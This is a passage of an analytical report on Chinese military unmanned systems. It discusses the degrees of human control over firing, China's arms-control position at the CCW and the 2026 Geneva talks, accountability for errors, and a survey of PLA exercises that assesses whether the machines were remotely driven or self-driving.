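With a human outside the loop (人在环外), the machine interprets the commander's intent and carries out the task by itself. The commander orders it to keep the crossroads safe until the infantry are across. Its software picks the firing position, classifies the tube and opens fire. People made their decisions before the vehicle left, when they set the area, the time limit and the kinds of target. This vehicle fits the usual description of an autonomous weapon. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement,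 militaries resist* describes such a weapon as a system that identifies, selects and engages targets without separate human authorisation for each attack.

| Decision | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human outside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to move | Operator steers | Commander sets the route or destination, software drives | Software picks a position that serves the commander's aim |
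| What to observe | Operator turns the camera | Commander assigns a sector, software scans it | Software chooses where to look |
| What counts as a target | Operator judges the picture | People define the categories, software proposes a match, operator checks it | People define the categories in advance, software applies them |
| Whether to fire | Operator fires | Operator approves the strike | Software fires within preset limits |

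English-language writers use the same terms differently. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch described people as "in the loop" if a robot needs their command for each attack, and "on the loop" if the robot attacks by itself but they oversee it and can override it. If the operator at the crossroads is busy with another vehicle and doesn't respond, the robot holds fire under an approval rule but shoots under a veto rule. A Chinese text that puts people "on the loop" may therefore describe tighter or looser control over firing than an English reader would assume, because the Chinese definition has people approve strikes when needed but doesn't make clear that every strike needs approval.

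### Why the label on the target matters so much

Deciding what counts as a target involves defining a category, such as "a person carrying a missile launcher", and judging whether a particular man on a roof belongs to it. People will nearly always define the category. Either people or software can do the judging, and software can get it badly wrong even when it is quite accurate.

The share of alarms that are correct is

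p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of people in view who really carry launchers, d is the proportion of launchers that the software detects, and f is the proportion of harmless people it flags by mistake. Suppose the vehicle sees 200 people during an afternoon and five of them have launchers, so p is 0.025. With d at 0.9 and f at 0.05, the software raises 4.5 correct alarms on average and 9.75 false ones. Only 32 percent of the alarms are correct. These numbers are invented, but any village with far more residents than fighters will produce a similar result.

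An operator who approves each shot can prevent many of these mistakes. If he rejects 80 percent of the false alarms, about two harmless people are shot at instead of nearly ten. If he rejects only half, because he is tired or has three other vehicles to watch, the number rises to about five. The benefit of requiring approval therefore depends on how much time the operator has and how good a picture he gets. An officer who receives a blurred image already labeled "launcher" will find it hard to judge whether the label is wrong.

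### Free to drive, not free to fire

A vehicle can have a great deal of freedom in one part of its work and none in another. In the US National Defense University article *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) call it a misconception that autonomy in particular functions makes the whole system autonomous. Norinco's P60, for example, may be able to choose its own path, but it is a cargo carrier with no weapons to fire.

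In some crewed vehicles the arrangement is reversed, and people do the driving while software makes some of the firing decisions. By unofficial accounts, the PLA's Type 100 tank has a system that defends it against incoming weapons. Such systems generally detect a rocket and fire at it automatically, because a rocket travelling at 250 metres a second from 100 metres away arrives in 0.4 seconds, too soon for a crew member to approve the shot. Automatic fire at a projectile is much easier to justify than automatic fire at a person, though the interception can still hurt infantry walking alongside.

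Driving and firing are harder to separate in a moving fight. When software sets where a vehicle stops, it also determines what the vehicle can see and hit. If the vehicle stops in the open, it may come under fire, and its operator then has seconds to approve return fire. Better driving software could therefore put more pressure on the operator, even if the rule requiring a person to approve firing stays the same.

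The 2023 article on manned-unmanned teaming in PLA Daily does not make clear who would decide to fire. It calls for unmanned platforms that can manoeuvre by themselves and are armed well enough to serve as an extended "arm" (臂膀) of the crewed platform, which suggests that the crew would choose the targets. But the unmanned platforms would also have some independence in carrying out orders, so an order to attack a trench could leave the choice of individual targets to the machine.

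### From operating machines to setting rules

Chinese military commentary also describes the human role as changing in stages. People first operate machines, then people and machines coordinate, and finally machines act alone. These stages roughly match the three loop positions, but they also include a prediction that development leads to machines acting alone. Proponents of this view describe coordination as today's norm.

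That description goes further than the public evidence supports for land vehicles, since operators still steer the armed robots in drills. It fits aircraft somewhat better, at least for the 200-drone swarm. Anyone who calls coordination the norm may be thinking of the newest equipment, or may count any task that people and machines do together as coordination, even an infantry squad working beside a remotely driven robot.

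Wu Mingxi, a weapons scientist in Norinco's research system, has given the best-known version of such a sequence. People and machines swap the main and supporting roles between his first two stages, as in the slogan about machines becoming the main force. In the early stage, people control the fighting before, during and after an action. In the middle stage, the platforms can mostly act by themselves, and human control is limited and auxiliary but still crucial. Wu calls the advanced stage "规则有人、行动无人", which means that people make the rules and machines act. People design the operation in advance and fix how machines may behave in different conditions, then intervene very little.

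In Wu's last stage, people would write the list of permitted targets, and software would make all four decisions at the crossroads. People would still have authority, but they would exercise it earlier, before anyone knows that a man with a drainpipe will step onto a roof. Rules can deal with a good part of this problem, for example by forbidding fire at anyone who has not fired first. But if the man's tube is a launcher, a rule that strict would let him shoot first.

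Most of the examples in Wu's book, available in English as *Intelligent wars*, illustrate an earlier stage. They include the tracking of Osama bin Laden, the strike on the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and the remote assassination of an Iranian nuclear scientist. In each case people had chosen the individual target long before the attack, and machines helped to find him or to deliver the weapon. These cases are good evidence that unmanned systems extend the reach of human decisions, but they give little reason to think a machine can make such decisions well.

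### Three readings of the PLA's intentions

Foreign analysts draw different conclusions from this material. Some think the PLA wants machines to support human judgement. They take descriptions of machines as the main force to mean that machines would face the risks at the front, while officers would still make decisions about killing.

Many PLA Daily articles in Lim's count reserve final authority for the human commander. Iida reports an expectation that "human-machine collaborative decision making" will become the norm, with AI and officers complementing each other. A brief from the Royal Australian Air Force contrasts a Chinese emphasis on software that integrates autonomous systems into air operations with an American emphasis on advanced autonomy. According to Chinese statements about the robot wolves, a person has to confirm before the weapon fires.

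The robot wolf statements are the most specific evidence because they concern a real armed machine and the decision to fire. They also fit what the drills show. But they describe a product at one stage of development, and the people making them have an obvious interest in calming the audience. Nobody can verify the confirmation step from television footage, because a robot that waits for approval looks the same as one that fires by itself after a pause. The step may also be a software setting that an engineer could remove without changing the hardware.

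"Final authority" is also a broad term. It covers a commander who approves every shot and, arguably, one who approves a mission in the morning and lets the machines choose targets for the rest of the day. Iida's shared decision-making is broader still, since the PLA writers he describes expect AI to take part in command as well as inform it.

Other analysts expect, based on research and purchases, that the PLA will delegate the use of force to machines. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suspect that the leadership will be tempted to do so because it distrusts its own officers. Baptista and Potkin found Chinese patents and tenders for drones that recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. CNA warns that US and allied forces defending Taiwan could face strike platforms and autonomous drone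 swarms.

City fighting makes this reading more plausible. Concrete walls block radio signals, and opponents meet at a few metres' distance, so a robot inside a building may have neither the link nor the time for a human decision. The Chinese scheme for six robots inside a building would face this problem, but it contains no firing rules. It is therefore weak evidence that the use of force has been delegated to machines. The omission also counts against the view that human approval is a settled principle, because military researchers would probably have written such a principle into their model.

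Most of the technical evidence concerns moving, observing and recognising. A drone that tracks a truck by itself has taken over three of the four decisions but may still wait for permission to attack. CNA's warning is also about what opponents could face, and "autonomous" may mean only that a swarm flies in formation without pilots. The research does show that the PLA is acquiring the parts needed for a machine to attack on its own. Once a machine can find a target, classify it and aim, removing the remaining human decision is technically easy, and leaders could do it quickly in a war. This seems to me the serious argument for expecting them to delegate the use of force to machines, and it holds even if nobody has decided to do so yet.

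A third view is that the PLA has not settled the matter. One reason is that Chen and Stewart found almost nothing about autonomy in the most authoritative texts. Another is that officers disagree openly in less authoritative ones, and armies usually don't let serving officers argue in public against a firm rule.

Public silence is weak evidence, though, because the PLA could have classified rules on when an armed robot may fire, and the public debate might concern only the distant future. Still, the view that the question is undecided explains more of the record than the other two views. It explains why a newspaper keeps repeating a vague statement about human authority, and why laboratories build target recognition without stating who approves firing.

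### An armed vehicle out of contact

The rule of human approval is hardest to apply when the radio link is lost. Without a signal, the vehicle at the crossroads can wait, turn back or carry on, but its commander also needs a rule for whether it may fire.

The strictest rule locks the weapon as soon as the vehicle loses its link to the operator. This prevents it from shooting anyone without approval, but an enemy can then disarm every robot in the street by jamming the link. A looser rule lets the vehicle finish an attack that a person approved before the link failed. This works for a bunker but is dangerous when the target is a person, because an armed man on a roof may put down his weapon and raise his hands five seconds after the approval. To limit this risk, the approval could expire after a few seconds or apply only while the camera keeps the same target in view.

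An even looser rule lets the vehicle defend itself. A robot has no life to protect, so shooting a person to save it is harder to justify than shooting to save a soldier. The rule makes more sense if the robot is shielding infantry. The loosest rule lets the vehicle attack anything on its list within a marked area, which puts people outside the loop for as long as the jamming lasts. A force could therefore keep people on the loop in peacetime drills but outside it for much of a real battle, without changing its official doctrine.

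Speed creates similar pressure even when the link works. Suppose the vehicle needs one second to detect the man, one to send the picture, four for the operator to decide, half a second to receive the reply and another half to aim. It fires after seven seconds. If the man needs only six to aim and fire a missile, the operator's approval arrives too late. Without the operator and the radio, the vehicle would fire after 1.5 seconds. Smoke, armour or a better position can help, as they did long before robots existed. But commanders can see the losses caused by waiting for a human decision much more easily than they can count the civilians it saves.

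### China's position at the United Nations

China has taken part for years in talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the CCW as a 1980 framework treaty with five protocols for particular kinds of weapon. One protocol bans blinding lasers, and in 2016 China cited it as a model for rules on autonomous weapons. In 2018 the Chinese delegation said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not extend that support to a ban on developing or producing them.

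A Chinese working paper of July 2022 divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It lists five basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons. This most naturally means that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. The table applies them to the vehicle at the crossroads when people are outside the loop, assuming that its commander can recall it by radio and that engineers finalized its software before the mission.

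| Characteristic | Meaning in the Chinese paper | The vehicle at the crossroads |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough means to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the whole task | Yes, if nobody steps in |
| No termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No, while the link works |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills regardless of conditions, setting and target | No, it has a list of targets |
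| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No |

The vehicle that selects and shoots a man on a roof without human approval lacks three of the five characteristics, so a ban on weapons with all five would not cover it. Wu's final stage, in which people make rules and machines act, would be allowed for the same reason. An old anti-personnel mine would also fall outside the ban because it cannot learn, though other rules apply to mines. A weapon with all five characteristics would be almost useless to an army because it would kill the army's own soldiers and nobody could switch it off, so China would give up very little by banning it.

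The paper's standard for acceptable weapons is much stricter than this suggests. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. A vehicle that keeps shooting after it loses contact doesn't meet this standard, because nobody can suspend it, but it doesn't have all five of the unacceptable characteristics either. Most of the armed robots that an army might want to build fall into the wide gap between the two definitions.

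Defenders of the Chinese approach can fairly reply that a narrow ban is easier to agree on, and that states could provide most of the restrictions by writing strict rules for the acceptable category. But the value of the position then depends on rules that do not exist. The Jerusalem Post's broader definition would immediately cover the vehicle at the crossroads.

China's voting record adds little clarity. It abstained when the UN General Assembly first voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons in 2023. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold, in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), treats as a sign of broad support for international controls, but the total doesn't show what any one military power would accept. Beijing's call for stronger multilateral arms control and cooperation on peaceful technology, reported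 in China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), is also too general to show this.

The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was a better test. A group of government experts had been drafting possible treaty elements since 2024. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states accepted this work as a basis for negotiations by September 2026, up from 42 a year earlier. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting, includes China among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol.

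The conference did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty on AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night. "Protocol" became "instrument", which left open whether the result would be binding. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three the draft no longer mentioned negotiating or prohibitions. States agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty, but an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reports the same outcome, with 2028 as the target date.

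Løvold names Russia and the United States as the states that weakened the text, and does not name China. So China behaved more cooperatively in Geneva than either of them, at least in public. But it gave up nothing by cooperating, because any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, and China could count on Russia to do so. Even if a protocol had passed, it might have adopted China's narrow definition. Still, China's position has been fairly consistent since 2016, which is some evidence that it was not just for show at one conference.

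During the same week, according to the US account cited in Bot Mutiny, Xi Jinping and President Trump discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. Xi had agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have made no comparable promise about the machine gun at the crossroads.

### Who answers for an error

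In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), including China, endorsed guiding principles under which people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons and cannot transfer accountability to machines. This doesn't settle which person would be accountable if an unmanned vehicle mistook a plumber's drainpipe for a weapon and killed him.

With a human in the loop, an investigator would question the operator who pressed the trigger and any superior who gave an unlawful order. With a human on the loop, the investigator would start with the operator who approved the shot, but he may reply that the software labelled the tube a launcher and gave him four seconds to decide. The investigator would then have to ask who decided that one person should supervise so many vehicles. With a human outside the loop, nobody chose to shoot the plumber. The commander chose the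 area and the target list, engineers trained the software, and some office accepted it for service, and each of them may have acted reasonably.

The law of war partly addresses this. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined, commanders must act to prevent violations they know about, and states must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. A commander who sends the vehicle out again after two similar mistakes would find that decision hard to defend. The protocol also makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, so China could owe compensation even if no individual were guilty, though this would help the family more than it would deter other careless commanders.

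Investigators would need records of the picture the operator saw, the software's label, the time he took and the limits the commander had set. They would also need to find out why the software mistook a drainpipe for a launcher, which is difficult with neural networks. The Chinese review of aircraft teaming by 吕, 冉 and colleagues gives particular attention to making deep learning explainable, so engineers in the field know of the problem.

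PLA commanders share authority with political officers and Party committees, which makes it harder to assign responsibility for a strike. If a committee approved the plan, a commander approved the target list and an operator approved the shot, each can blame the others. An operator who expects to take the blame may refuse doubtful shots, which protects civilians. But he may also come to prefer a system that leaves him out of the decision, since nobody could then ask him why he approved the shot.

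## What units have practised on land, in the air and at sea

Reports of PLA exercises often leave unclear whether anyone was operating an armed robot, and so whether an investigator would have an operator to question. Many consist of a minute of television or a few captioned photographs. They usually show which machines took part and what they did, but anyone controlling them may be out of frame.

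### Supply and rescue

In late January 2025, units of the Xinjiang Military District tested new ways of getting supplies to forward troops on a high plateau. According to Vartanian, an analyst at the US Army War College, a damaged road held up the trucks, so the soldiers got out and moved the loads onward with robot dogs, small drones, a spring-assisted handcart and exoskeletons (wearable frames that help with lifting). Chinese television reported that tracked unmanned vehicles, drones and exoskeletons moved heavy loads such as ammunition crates, while the robot dogs hauled lighter boxes of provisions. Vartanian does not list the tracked vehicles, so their part in the test is a little uncertain.

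The drones could probably carry the least. Chinese manufacturers publish few details, but Vartanian gives figures for two comparable drones, one that lifts about 25 kilograms and flies for an hour, and another that lifts about 20 kilograms and flies for three hours. At 25 kilograms a flight, moving a tonne of ammunition would take 40 flights. Norinco's P60 could carry that tonne in one trip if it could get past the damage that stopped the trucks.

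The account doesn't make clear whether the ground robots drove themselves or soldiers steered them. A robot dog that follows the soldier in front of it looks much like one steered by a soldier behind it. The trucks also carried just the equipment the situation called for, so the damaged road was probably part of the plan. The test is therefore decent evidence that the machines can carry loads at altitude, but little evidence that they would save time when a road is damaged without warning. Unmanned vehicles had already delivered supplies and evacuated casualties over difficult ground at a PLA logistics competition in August 2024. Vartanian mentions this too, but again doesn't indicate who controlled the vehicles.

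In *我的“异想天开”被肯定了* ("My 'wild idea' won approval"), published in PLA Daily, Wu Shirong, a corporal in the 76th Group Army, tells how he built a remote-controlled tracked carrier for his company (吴, 黄 and 王, 2026). Wu, a machine gunner with a vocational-school education, got the idea while unloading trucks in nearly 40-degree heat. Other soldiers laughed at him, but his company commander found him technical advisers, and the battalion helped with materials. The hardest part was the remote control. When he took the finished vehicle to a field camp on the plateau the following year, it broke down almost at once, and the others asked whether it worked at all.

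The repair company got it running again within hours. More faults followed, and Wu fixed them one by one. In a recent exercise between opposing companies, he used the carrier to move supplies and bring back the wounded. PLA Daily usually reports problems only after somebody has solved them, and this story follows that pattern. It is also partly meant to promote supportive officers. But it makes clear that Wu was driving the carrier. It also suggests that factory-made carriers were scarce in this company, because a machine gunner probably wouldn't have spent his free time rebuilding one dozens of times if he could have borrowed one.

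The joint Chinese and Lao medical exercise of September 2026 used unmanned equipment on a larger scale. On 9 September in Vientiane, drones surveyed a wide area, robot dogs assessed disaster sites, and tracked vehicles carried people playing the injured. Global Times reports that the machines took part in every stage, from finding casualties and delivering supplies to treatment at medical facilities in the rear. An officer of the search and rescue team called this a key step towards using such equipment systematically.

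A participant gave the rule as "human-led, unmanned-assisted". This is close to the first half of the slogan that Chen and Stewart quote, in which people are the main force and machines support them. The rule describes who is in charge of the rescue, but not how the machines move. The report doesn't specify whether a vehicle drove itself to the ambulance or a soldier steered it the whole way, and a medic could lead the work in either case. Photographs show the equipment on muddy, uneven ground, which is harder to cross than a parade route. But nobody in a humanitarian exercise has a reason to jam the radios or shoot at the vehicles, so an evacuation vehicle that works in Vientiane might still fail to bring back a wounded soldier in a war.

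### Mine clearing

On 20 April 2026, PLA Daily reported that the 82nd Group Army had trouble in land trials of unmanned mine-clearing equipment. The machines had communication faults and coordinated poorly with the crewed vehicles that accompanied them, such as the Mengshi, a four-wheel-drive military car.

According to Takshashila, the manufacturer had expected a test on flat ground, but the brigade used a training area full of barbed wire, trenches and tetrahedral obstacles, the four-pointed blocks that armies set out to stop vehicles. An anxious company technician quietly asked the deputy brigade commander to ease up a little. The deputy commander refused, saying that a test exists to find problems and that lowering the standard to let equipment pass could get soldiers killed.

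Each of those obstacles makes both navigation and communication harder, which an exercise on a flat field would not have shown. A trench forces the unmanned vehicle to find another route, and the ground may block its radio when it drives into a dip. If the crewed vehicle detects the mines and the unmanned one destroys them, as Takshashila infers, the crew has to send positions accurate to perhaps a metre over a link that keeps failing.

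The deputy commander operated the equipment himself, but "operated" could mean steering it by hand or pressing a button and watching. PLA Daily's description of the machines as "highly intelligent and information-based" doesn't clarify which. The story is mainly about an honest officer who resists pressure from industry, so details about the software would add little to it. The case therefore counts as unclear, though it is better evidence of what goes wrong than most footage.

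Chinese armoured units were practising this kind of work remotely by August 2019. Rovery's *Chinese armoured units conducts high-altitude drills with unmanned systems* lists "remote ground clearance operations" among the phases of an exercise.

### Assault

That exercise lasted several days on the Qinghai-Tibet plateau, in snow and at altitudes of up to 4,200 metres. Type 99A tanks attacked targets, drones flew in swarms, and troops practised using crewed and unmanned systems together. Chinese television called it the first exercise to combine Chinese armour with robots at such altitudes. Rovery calls the unit the "76th Synthetic Brigade", formerly of the "21st Group". The Chinese word for "combined arms" (合成) also means "synthetic", so this was most likely a combined arms brigade of the 76th Group Army, Corporal Wu's formation.

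The exercise is mainly useful as evidence that a Chinese armoured unit was trying out mixed groups six years before the 2025 parade. The defence publisher Janes noticed it only some time afterwards, which shows that outsiders can miss even exercises shown on Chinese television. Apart from the remote clearance work, it is unclear who controlled the robots or what they contributed to the tank attack.

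Militarnyi's *Chinese Military Tested Robotic Dogs in an Offensive* reports that a robot dog armed with a rifle took part in assault drills during Golden Dragon 2024, a joint exercise with Cambodia. Defense Mirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* describes Chinese television footage from July 2025 of larger robots, called robot wolves, training with infantry. The robots carried rifles, rocket launchers or surveillance equipment and kept up with the soldiers as they climbed and crossed grassy hills. Drone operators supported them with small attack drones.

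A member of the brigade, Hu Te, told the broadcaster that it was the first time he had "commanded and operated" a robot wolf. Operating the robot means steering it, but commanding it might mean only telling it to go to the next ridge. Hu's remark is good evidence that a soldier was responsible for the wolf and that the unit had only just received it, but it doesn't show how much of the wolf's walking he controlled. Militarnyi's report of a rifle-carrying robot dog in an assault unit may well describe the same training, so the count at the end of this section treats the two as one case.

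The clearest assault case came a month later, in the August 2025 drill with goggles and hand controllers. Army Recognition's *China tests FPV controlled ground drones with rocket launchers* identifies the troops as armoured infantry of the 83rd Group Army and dates the television footage to 22 August. The soldiers trained in a partly built-up area with 120-millimetre rocket launchers and heavy machine guns. Some of the drones carried loudspeakers, which might be used to demand a surrender or control a crowd. The goggles and controllers leave no reasonable doubt that soldiers were driving the drones remotely.

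Army Recognition sees an advantage in this simplicity. Russian and American robot vehicles had trouble with autonomy, reliability and working with troops, and direct steering might avoid some of that. The argument is sound for autonomy, because the operator chooses the vehicle's path, but much weaker for reliability. The Uran-9's poor radio link was a large part of its trouble in Syria, and a vehicle steered by live video needs a good link more than any other. The footage doesn't show how far away the operators were, whether anyone jammed the signal or how many rockets hit. It does suggest that these vehicles need many people to operate them, because an operator in goggles can steer only one vehicle and can hardly watch his own surroundings.

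TVB News' *Chinese military kicks off annual training of 2026* (2026) reports that the 79th Group Army used robot dogs and explosive drones on 4 January, in the first drills of the PLA's 2026 training year. The next day, Chinese television showed the ZRY222 vehicle with infantry. Army Recognition doesn't identify the unit, but Narang links the vehicle's parade formation to the 71st Group Army and says the vehicle entered service in 2024.

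The operators seem to have controlled the ZRY222 from a nearby vehicle, so this case also counts as remote driving, though the evidence is somewhat weaker than the goggles. The vehicle is also associated with sensors that could help it navigate when satellite signals or radio fail. That ability would be a step towards self-driving, but it is inferred from the type of equipment and does not appear in the footage. Army Recognition reads the broadcast as a move from staged unveilings towards routine use, but one clip from the ceremonial start of the training year is weak evidence of that. A spare-parts system or use by several units would be stronger evidence.

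In April 2026 state media gave two very different impressions of Chinese ground robots. On the 19th, CGTN credited the drones, robot dogs and unmanned ground vehicles in the mock-city drill with reducing the risk to soldiers and raising efficiency. PLA Daily published its account of the mine-clearing trials the next day. Both may be accurate, since a rehearsed assault on familiar streets is easier than a trial designed to find faults. But CGTN didn't name the unit or the operators, and viewers can't tell how often the troops had practised the sequence before filming.

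Later reports give just as little detail. China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026), a video from August, shows robot dogs and "macro drones" (presumably a slip for "micro") training with unnamed troops. Neither this video nor 刘 and colleagues' September video of a counter-terrorism team indicates how the machines moved.

In an October report, China Military Online called the Gobi Desert drill by an armoured infantry company of the 76th Group Army an "autonomous coordinated training exercise". "Autonomous" probably means that the company organised the training itself, since the word describes the exercise and the report does not link it to the drones' software.

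*直击陆军第78集团军某旅机器狗实弹射击演练* (王, 石 and colleagues, 2026) shows the most recent case, in which robot dogs of a brigade in the 78th Group Army fired live ammunition on a field range in November 2026. According to the caption, they fired under "precise remote control" (远程精准操控). The caption doesn't give the distance, the number of hits or whether the dogs had to walk between shots. Keeping an operator at the controls makes sense even for a brigade that has better software, because a half-finished self-driving or targeting system would be most dangerous to nearby soldiers during a live-fire exercise.

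### What the Zhuhai air show added

The air show that opened in Zhuhai on 7 December 2026 was a display of what Chinese companies and the PLA want visitors to see. The PLA ground force had an indoor exhibition area for the first time, according to Global Times' *Airshow China* (2026), and the organisers set up a separate zone for unmanned systems in Lianzhou. China Military Online's *Digital and Intelligent Military Equipment Takes Spotlight at Airshow China 2026* (2026) reports more than 460 items in the weapons hall, over 30 percent of them new or upgraded, and a wider variety of unmanned systems.

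Norinco staged the mock assault described by 马 on 8 December. In its Chinese captions, Xinhua wrote that an "unmanned detachment grouped itself autonomously" (无人分队自主编组). Xinhua's *Dynamic demonstration of ground equipment exhibited at Airshow China* (2026), its English photo series on the same event, identifies the robot wolves but omits the claim. At the 2025 parade, by contrast, the stronger claims about the land vehicles were in English.

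Grouping could mean that software chose which vehicles should scout and which should attack, or equally that the vehicles moved to assigned places when somebody pressed a button. Software that could assign those tasks would be interesting even if people steered every vehicle by hand, because assigning tasks and driving are separate abilities. An audience can't tell whether software made the choice, particularly at a show that Xinhua describes as a mixture of virtual and real elements. A better test would be to remove one vehicle without warning and see whether the others divided up its work.

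The robot wolves attracted similar claims. ChinaTechNews' *China Showcases J-35A Stealth Fighter, Robot Wolf Swarms and Aero-Derivative Turbines* (2026) calls them "autonomous" and describes a standard body that takes different modules, including scouting sensors, mechanical arms for engineering work, rifles and rocket launchers. According to *机器狼“狼窝”来了* (2026), a preview of the show on the Chinese portal china.com, each wolf weighs about 70 kilograms, runs for about three hours and operates within two kilometres, and a pack can have up to 30 nodes in a "self-organising network" (自组网).

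That phrase refers to radios that find one another and pass messages along without a fixed base station, so a wolf behind a wall can reach its operator through another wolf. The wolves themselves may not be self-organising. The two-kilometre limit also suggests that they depend on an operator. A wolf's battery lasts three hours, and at its top speed of 15 kilometres an hour it covers two kilometres in eight minutes, so the limit most likely comes from the radio link. That link would matter much less if the wolf could finish its work alone.

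The preview also argues that the wolves have entered service, because exhibitors now show them as part of an army system rather than as a single attraction. This is weak evidence, since exhibitors can easily change how they display equipment. Hu Te's training in July 2025 is much better evidence that the PLA has them.

### In the air

The public record of Chinese exercises with crewed and unmanned aircraft is short, although aircraft ought to be ahead of ground vehicles because they don't have to navigate mud or ditches. Global Times' *PLA Air Force holds integration training with fighter jets, armed recon drone* (2023) reported that a GJ-2 armed reconnaissance drone trained in August 2023 with two J-16 fighters, which took off after it. The GJ-2 is a propeller aircraft and far slower than a J-16, so it would struggle to serve as a wingman in the usual sense. It would be more natural for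 the drone to loiter and look for targets while the fighters come and go.

People were flying the GJ-2 in that period. In another exercise that summer, over the deserts of northwest China, operators far from the airfield had to find, identify and attack several targets in one flight. Global Times described this kind of remote control as a method the regiment had developed that year. Operators no longer needed to be near the runway, even for take-off and landing, so an enemy who bombed the airfield wouldn't kill them. They still flew the aircraft and made the attack decisions.

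In December 2023, J-16s exercised with a GJ-2 drone, exchanging data through a control tower. If the tower loses contact, the pilots lose the drone's information, even when the aircraft are close enough to see each other. This arrangement fits Huanqiu's description of drones that coordinate with crewed aircraft mainly through ground stations. As in the other J-16 exercise, it is unclear whether the drone followed a preset route or an operator's commands.

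Nearly two years later, the air force released its first public footage of a stealth drone, the GJ-11, flying with a J-20 stealth fighter. Wei, in *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone*, describes the two aircraft as linked and notes that the footage comes from a promotional film for the air force's 76th anniversary. A data link is invisible, so the film can show only that the aircraft flew close together. The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) notes that the clip shows formation flying but no complex teaming. It is also unclear whether the drone flew itself until the pilot took over or whether somebody on the ground controlled it.

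The J-20 in the film was the single-seat version. The Aviationist takes this as a sign that a lone pilot can coordinate with a drone, although many observers had expected the job to need a second crew member. The film is weak evidence that one pilot is enough. Holding formation is easy, and if the drone did it alone or a ground crew flew it, the pilot had almost nothing extra to do. Giving the drone a new task while avoiding a missile is harder.

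In June 2026 it emerged that a J-20 brigade had helped to validate methods for teaming crewed and unmanned aircraft. The brigade's pilots would use these methods in a war, so its involvement is a stronger sign than a promotional film that teaming is nearing service. It also suggests that the air force has moved from passing information between aircraft, as in the control-tower exercise of 2023, to working out how they should fight together. The validation could have involved anything from a simulator session to a live attack, and the evidence doesn't establish whether a J-20 pilot has directed a drone in combat conditions or how much of the flying any drone did for itself.

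### At sea

The navy has the most settled practice of any service. In June 2026 the 10th Minesweeping Squadron of the Southern Theater Command exercised by day and night off Jiangmen in Guangdong province. Writing for the Jamestown Foundation, Camarena identifies two crewed minesweepers, the *Taishan* and the *Kaiping*. The *Kaiping*, a Type 082II, controlled at least one unmanned Type 529 minesweeping boat. Unmanned underwater vehicles searched for simulated mines, and at least two unmanned boats carried new mine-destroying charges that the navy first showed at the 2025 parade.

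Chinese designers want this same arrangement on land, with a crew outside the danger area directing a machine inside it. It works better at sea because open water offers a clear radio path and the boat doesn't need to judge the surface under it. Minesweeping crews adopted unmanned boats because mines kill people, and they did so before most of the theory was written. The navy introduced the Type 529 and the H/TJM-01 underwater vehicle in the 2000s and 2010s, before Xi Jinping called for "military intelligentization" or soon after.

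The exercise counts as remote driving because a crewed ship controlled the boat. The evidence is less direct than goggles would be, since the ship's crew could have steered the boat continuously or given it a series of waypoints to follow. The exercise reportedly took place under "complex electromagnetic conditions", a standard Chinese expression for interference and jamming. It is hard to know how demanding the exercise was without knowing the strength of the interference or the distance between ship and boat.

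Chinese writers want the next generation to do more. The Jamestown Foundation note cites a PLA Daily formula, "human strategic guidance + machine tactical execution", and an expectation that unmanned boats could act autonomously where the risk to crewed ships is high. These are proposals, and current units have more basic difficulties. The 11th Minesweeping Squadron in the Northern Theater Command had trouble learning to use new drones and a new command system. It responded in part by strengthening its Party organisation and including lessons to ensure that decisions about the drones came under Party guidance. If that means a committee has to approve changes during an operation, the boats could face long delays.

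Another navy unit provides the only clear case of scripted movement. PLA Daily's *“虎口拔牙”的智胜转型* (2026) describes a squadron that clears mines and unexploded ammunition from the shore. At the start of a drill in October, its drones set off towards the mudflats along preset routes. This method suits a survey because, if each drone flies parallel lines at a fixed spacing, the squadron knows afterwards which ground it has covered. A drone that chose its own route might find a bomb faster, but it could also miss ground that people later cross.

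### Who was driving

These accounts contain 24 cases of units working with unmanned machines. Six show remote driving, meaning there is evidence that a person controlled the machine over a link, including by flying a drone or directing a boat. One shows scripted movement, in which the machine follows a route that somebody fixed beforehand. None demonstrates self-driving, which would require evidence that the machine chose or changed its own path, for instance by finding a way round an obstacle that nobody had marked on its map. The other 17 cases are unclear.

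The count of zero covers army, air force and navy units. It excludes laboratory experiments, the Zhuhai show and the parade. Chinese laboratories have demonstrated self-driving, most clearly in the 5.5-kilometre cross-country run by Bu and colleagues.

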